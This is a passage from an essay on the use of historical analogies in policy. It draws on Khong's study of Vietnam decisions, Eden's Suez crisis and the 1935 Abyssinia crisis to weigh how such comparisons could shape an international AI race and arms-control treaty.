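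The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied this habit in *Analogies at War* (1992), a book about America's 1965 decision to fight in Vietnam. He found that historical comparisons shaped how officials understood the problem, what they thought was at stake and which options they expected to work. Officials tended to choose comparisons for surface similarities and to keep using them after colleagues had pointed out important differences. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued that South Vietnam was not another South Korea but did not change the decision.

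Anthony Eden made this mistake despite his experience of the Abyssinian crisis. As prime minister in 1956, he compared Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to Mussolini after Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain then joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt. The United States refused to support the pound, and Britain agreed to a ceasefire within days of the first landings. Financial pressure can therefore quickly stop a great power that depends on the state applying it, but neither the United States nor China depends on any other state to that extent.

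In the AI debate, a comparison with 1935 could make a rival government look like Mussolini and any compromise look like the Hoare–Laval plan. This would favour using force early, even on poor evidence of a violation. Opponents of a treaty could misuse the same history by treating the League's failure against Italy as proof that international pressure never works, although Greece gave way to it in 1925.

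Comparisons with other periods lead to different policies. A paper from the Hoover Institution compares the AI race to the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and recommends a détente based on AI arms control. That comparison fits the nuclear danger between Washington and Beijing better than the Abyssinia crisis of 1935 does, but it is less useful for understanding how a group of states could maintain an embargo.
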